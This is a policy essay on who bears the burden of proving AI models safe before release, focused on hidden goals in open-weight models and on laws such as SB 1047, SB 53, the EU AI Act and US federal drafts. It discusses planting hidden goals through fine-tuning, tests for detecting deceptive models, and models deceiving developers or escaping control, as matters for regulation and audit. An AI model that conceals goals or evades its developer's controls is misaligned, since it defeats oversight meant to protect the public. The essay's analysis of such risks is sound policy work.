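Requiring developers to produce the audit stops 29 harmful models and no sound ones. Requiring them to persuade as well stops the other 21 harmful models, but it blocks all 950 sound ones, or about 45 for each additional harmful one stopped. The added requirement is worthwhile only if releasing a harmful model does more than 45 times as much damage as releasing a sound one does good.

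A duty to produce evidence has drawbacks, because real audits cost money and sometimes raise false alarms. The example also assumes that developers will report any hidden goal they find.

### Who has the information

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case against France, which was about to resume nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The court refused. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, arguing that the burden of proof should fall on the party that threatens irreversible damage, because that party may hold most of the information about it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply his reasoning to AI and conclude that states should not let developers put AI products on the market until people fully understand the possible harms.

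Weeramantry's reasoning is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but a weaker one for making them persuade the regulator. Once a developer has handed over everything it knows, the regulator has the same information, and the argument no longer favours either side. Requiring full understanding of a model is also close to requiring proof that it has no hidden goals, which no developer can provide.

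Unlike a factory owner, who may know what is in the waste, an AI developer may have no idea whether its model has a hidden goal. But it has the means to find out: the weights, the training data, the staff and the computing power. A law based on the information argument should therefore require developers to investigate, as well as to disclose what they already know.

International law gives little support for going further and reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this lacks sufficient international backing. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden. States can still reverse it by agreement. Under a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report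 studies showing that this would not be hazardous.

Developers may also gain from not checking for hidden goals, as chemical manufacturers did from not testing under the American law that Sachs criticises. Suppose an audit costs a developer 1, and release earns it 10. If the audit has a 2.9 per cent chance of finding a harmful goal and so preventing release, it costs the developer 1.29 on average. If a bad release would cost other people 500, the audit saves them 14.5 on average, but a developer that counts only its own costs and income won't run it.

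Liability could correct this, since a company that expected to pay for the harm would want to know about it beforehand. But the harm from a hidden goal might exceed the company's assets, or might look like ordinary error, in which case nobody would sue.

### Waiting for proof of harm

Some critics of AI regulation want the government to have much better evidence before it acts. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which said a California safety bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". They also discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more.

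In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring strong evidence of harm before regulators act can itself be a mistake, because regulators will neglect risks that are hard to study. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. The three researchers want governments to start with rules that help people find and study the risks of AI.

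The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be self-serving, but it doesn't show that such a demand is always wrong. Tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm, whereas an AI developer may have none to conceal. Still, the argument behind the comparison addresses a gap in McGinnis's proposal. Regulators won't know more about hidden goals in five years unless somebody looks for them, and the people best placed to look may prefer not to.

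*Beyond the Binary* makes a similar point about misuse. It warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because people may not learn that an open model has crossed a dangerous threshold until someone has misused it.

A plausible suspicion seems enough to justify requiring developers to produce evidence, since a needless audit wastes only money and a little time. Keeping a useful model private indefinitely requires a stronger justification. Someone who rejects the strongest forms of precaution can therefore still support compulsory audits.

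### Cost, independence and closed-model standards

The main practical objection to such a duty is that it would favour large companies. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, auditing them all would cost more than $2 billion. Casper and colleagues point out that tests for tampering are especially expensive because testers must fine-tune each model to see what it can become. They add that new models keep appearing and differ in their design.

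A sensible law would not cover every model. Even among Hugging Face's ten most downloaded text generators, some were about 400 times larger than others. But the threshold has to suit open developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill based on a framework that covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a model that its developer gives away. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would work better, though it would require measuring them first.

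It is harder to set rules for adapted models. A student who fine-tunes an open model at home can't afford an alignment audit, yet fine-tuning is how researchers plant hidden goals. A law could place the main duty on the original developer and ask adapters only to record what they changed, but it would then miss goals that an adapter planted on purpose.

Another objection is that developers would be judging themselves. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Older industries have had the same problem. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in an accident that killed all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe.

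Hiring outsiders solves only part of this problem if the developer chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark and a recommendation that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but evaluators who want to be hired again still have another.

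Open developers also object that regulators base their standards on closed models. A closed developer can promise to monitor its users and switch the model off. If a law treats those promises as the normal way to show safety, an open developer can't meet the standard, however safe its model is.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) agree that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook risks particular to open ones. They propose a set of approaches for open models. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all of approaches one to four, and most met none of them.

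The review measures how developers test their models, so it doesn't establish that the other 36 families are dangerous. But it suggests that few open developers will produce this kind of evidence voluntarily. Critics of the requirement can cite the same finding, since a law that made these approaches compulsory immediately would delay nearly every open release. Casper is an author of the RAND review, *Pitfalls* and the paper on open technical problems, so the three works aren't independent.

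### What researchers would have developers show

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, sets out policies originally meant for the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023. He criticizes companies' voluntary policies for treating AI as safe until an auditor proves it dangerous. For models above a certain size, he would instead require developers to give affirmative evidence of safety before both development and deployment. At a minimum, he says, governments should require compelling evidence that a model won't deceive people on its own initiative. His other examples include evidence that the developer understands how the system reaches its conclusions and knows all the facts it has learned.

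The demand about deception is close to a no-hidden-goals requirement, and it also covers closed models. Miotti concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", and he calls this concerning. He thinks companies are responsible for solving the problem and may have to find new methods. Until they do, his rule would stop development above the threshold. He would probably not see that halt as a defect, because he also proposes a ban on still larger models outside a single international institution. The concession is more damaging for anyone who wants capable models to be available eventually.

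Elsewhere he softens the demand, saying that developers need only keep risk below an acceptable level. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes this its whole proposal, so it is a clear example of the bounded-risk form. Regulators would list the kinds of catastrophe that concern them and set a maximum probability for each. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

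Both proposals appeal to nuclear safety, where regulators use similar numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires that reactor designs be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Miotti also cites a limit of 0.1 per cent on a reactor's chance of increasing cancer among its neighbours. Wasil and colleagues explain a similar figure for fatal reactor accidents more carefully, as 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans already face. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks because engineers understand how reactors fail and have decades of data on pumps and valves.

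A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be harder to meet the more often hidden goals lead to a loss of control. Suppose again that 5 per cent of models have a harmful hidden goal before any audit. If one in 100 such goals led to a loss of control, the limit would allow a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful goal, and an audit would have to catch about 98 per cent of them. If one in ten did, the audit would have to catch 99.8 per cent. The illustrative limit also leaves open whether it applies to each model or each year.

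Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from its training. One cognitive test they suggest bears directly on hidden goals. Researchers would train many models, some deceptive, and choose situations in which they all behave identically. The developer would then have to identify the deceptive ones using only their internal workings.

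A developer that passed would have shown that its tools can find at least some concealment that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. The paper acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Such tools have since found some planted behaviours in AuditBench, but not reliably.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness instead of a single test. Developers could publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as biologists apply for access to the health records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't expose the weights. National AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology. Under the proposal,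 some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

These tiers protect against misuse better than they protect against hidden goals. Vetting researchers keeps a model away from criminals, but it doesn't change what the model does when an honest researcher runs it. A restricted tier would still help, because fewer copies would exist if something went wrong, and the researchers might find a hidden goal before wider release. It works best as a stage in an audit, with public release depending on what the researchers find.

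### Building a safety case

A developer could present its evidence to a regulator as a safety case, which starts with a precise claim about a particular model in a particular setting. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the overall claim. A reviewer can challenge any part. A safety case is more useful than a long list of test results because it exposes the assumptions that connect the tests to the conclusion.

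Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a medium-sized coding model, and the regulator allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden goal in the model leads to a catastrophe.

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nobody planted a hidden goal. | Records of the training data, the starting weights and everyone who had access |
| Audit | The chance that the model has a harmful hidden goal is about 3 per cent. | A starting estimate of 5 per cent, and an audit that catches about 41 per cent of planted goals |
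| Ability | If the model has such a goal, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most 1 in 300. | Fine-tuned versions fail tasks easier than any known route to a catastrophe |
| Conclusion | The overall chance is at most 1 in 10,000. | 3 per cent of 1 in 300 |

Software tools built after release could raise the overall risk far more than a failed audit would. Nobody knows whether the audit works on goals that arise in training, but if it catches none of them, the chance of a hidden goal is 5 per cent and the overall risk rises only to 1 in 6,000. Suppose instead that the audit works as claimed, but two years after release somebody builds tools that raise the model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 330, which is 30 times the limit.

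The weakest premise is therefore that the model will remain unable to cause a catastrophe whatever other people add to it. An open developer, unlike a closed one, can't simply promise to recheck the model each year. A regulator should spend most of its time on that premise, perhaps by asking how much new tools have improved older models of similar size.

The developer of a frontier model may not be able to claim that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. If a hidden goal in such a model would certainly lead to a catastrophe, the audit alone has to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, which means catching 99.8 per cent of harmful goals. The safety-case format doesn't make that easier, but it lets the regulator see which number is missing.

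### California's retreat from "reasonably exclude"

California came closest to making developers show that their models were safe before release. Senate Bill 1047, as introduced in February 2024, would have exempted developers of very large models from most of its duties if they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer would have had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one, even after other people modified it.

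This is similar in strictness to the version of the requirement that allows no appreciable risk. But it concerned a model's capabilities, not its goals, so developers would have met it with an inability argument. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still release its model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

Legislators had weakened the bill considerably by August. Druzin and colleagues quote the later text, under which a developer would assess whether its model could cause "critical harm" and take "reasonable care" to prevent it. This standard judges the developer's conduct, so a careful developer complies even if its model turns out to have a hidden goal. In a lawsuit, the state would ordinarily have to prove carelessness. Critical harms included cases where a model, acting with little human oversight, caused mass casualties or at least $500 million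 of damage by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A model with a hidden goal could cause such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The bill also shows how a rule can exclude open models by accident. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. An early definition of shutdown seemed to include copies on other people's computers, which developers of open models cannot switch off. The final text covered only copies that the developer controlled.

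Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of serious incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law therefore covers some hidden goals once someone has discovered them, but it does not require developers to persuade anyone that a model is safe before release.

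New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), how California applies its own law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but developers of the most advanced open models must still carry out these evaluations. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that European law also requires the regulator to match its demands to their purpose and not overburden developers.

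A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of the risks they must consider. This is a bounded-risk rule, and the developer proposes the limit. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

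### Bills in Congress

American federal proposals differ mainly in who has to go to court. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could block the release of an unsafe model and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. Developers would then have to provide evidence of their precautions on request, but not necessarily evidence about a model's goals.

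Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to act. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and submit to regular outside reviews. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. Only that department could try to stop a model, and Baker Botts explains that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

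Under this draft, the government could not stop a release just because an audit had found a hidden goal. It would also need evidence that the goal posed an imminent danger on that scale. In the invented group of 1,000 models, it might therefore be unable to stop the release of many of the 29 whose harmful goals the audit had found.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the House bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a new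 version in November that added the risk from AI systems that design their own successors.

### California's November recommendations

California may go further than any of these. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that creates a register of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke, and companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

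Officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. None of this has legal force unless the legislature adopts it.

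The table sets out how these laws and proposals divide the work as of late November 2026.

| Law or proposal | What developers must provide | What the government must show to intervene | Hidden goals | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Grounds to "reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities, or else safeguards | A breach of these duties | Only through abilities | Covered |
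| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | An assessment and reasonable care | Lack of care | Some harm from models acting alone | Covered |
| SB 53 (in force) | A framework, model reports and incident reports | A breach of these duties | Some, once discovered | Covered |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | A breach or a serious risk, with a proportionate response | Through loss of control | Covered if most advanced |
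| Senate draft (September 2026) | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | That a model is unsafe, if the company sues | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Test results and outside reviews | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a judge, before it can act | If the model could escape control | No special rule reported |
| California's recommendations (November 2026) | Compliance with state standards, checked by licensed auditors | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control | Through loss of control | No special rule reported |

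None of these would make a developer show that a model has no hidden goals before publishing its weights. Most would have developers produce evidence and leave the government to justify stopping a model. Companies sometimes do more than these would require. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it delayed the release for further safety tests and fine-tuned the model for harmful uses in biology and hacking to see how dangerous it could become. Those tests concerned misuse, and as *Beyond the Binary* points out, the company used its own framework without outside oversight.

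### Before or after release

Whether court review comes before or after a shutdown matters far more for open weights than for closed models. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay available until the government had convinced a judge. Under California's recommendations, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the developer would have to ask a court to suspend it. The choice affects days or weeks of service for a closed model, but either power is nearly useless against an open one a day after publication, because thousands of people may have the file.

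Requiring developers to prove they can shut a model down, another of California's recommendations, has the same difficulty. A requirement that covered every copy would forbid open release entirely. If it covered only the developer's own copies, any open developer could satisfy it, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the other copies.

A rule that puts the burden of persuasion on the government can therefore work for open weights only if the government receives the evidence before publication, with enough time to read it and act. Requiring early evidence need not shift that burden to the developer. For instance, a rule could require a developer to submit its audit sixty days before release, then let it publish unless the government obtained an order blocking release.

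The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing AI models before release. Tech Policy Press reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by NVIDIA and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The exclusion seems to cover both American and Chinese models. If the report is right, the government reviews models that developers could still withdraw after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.
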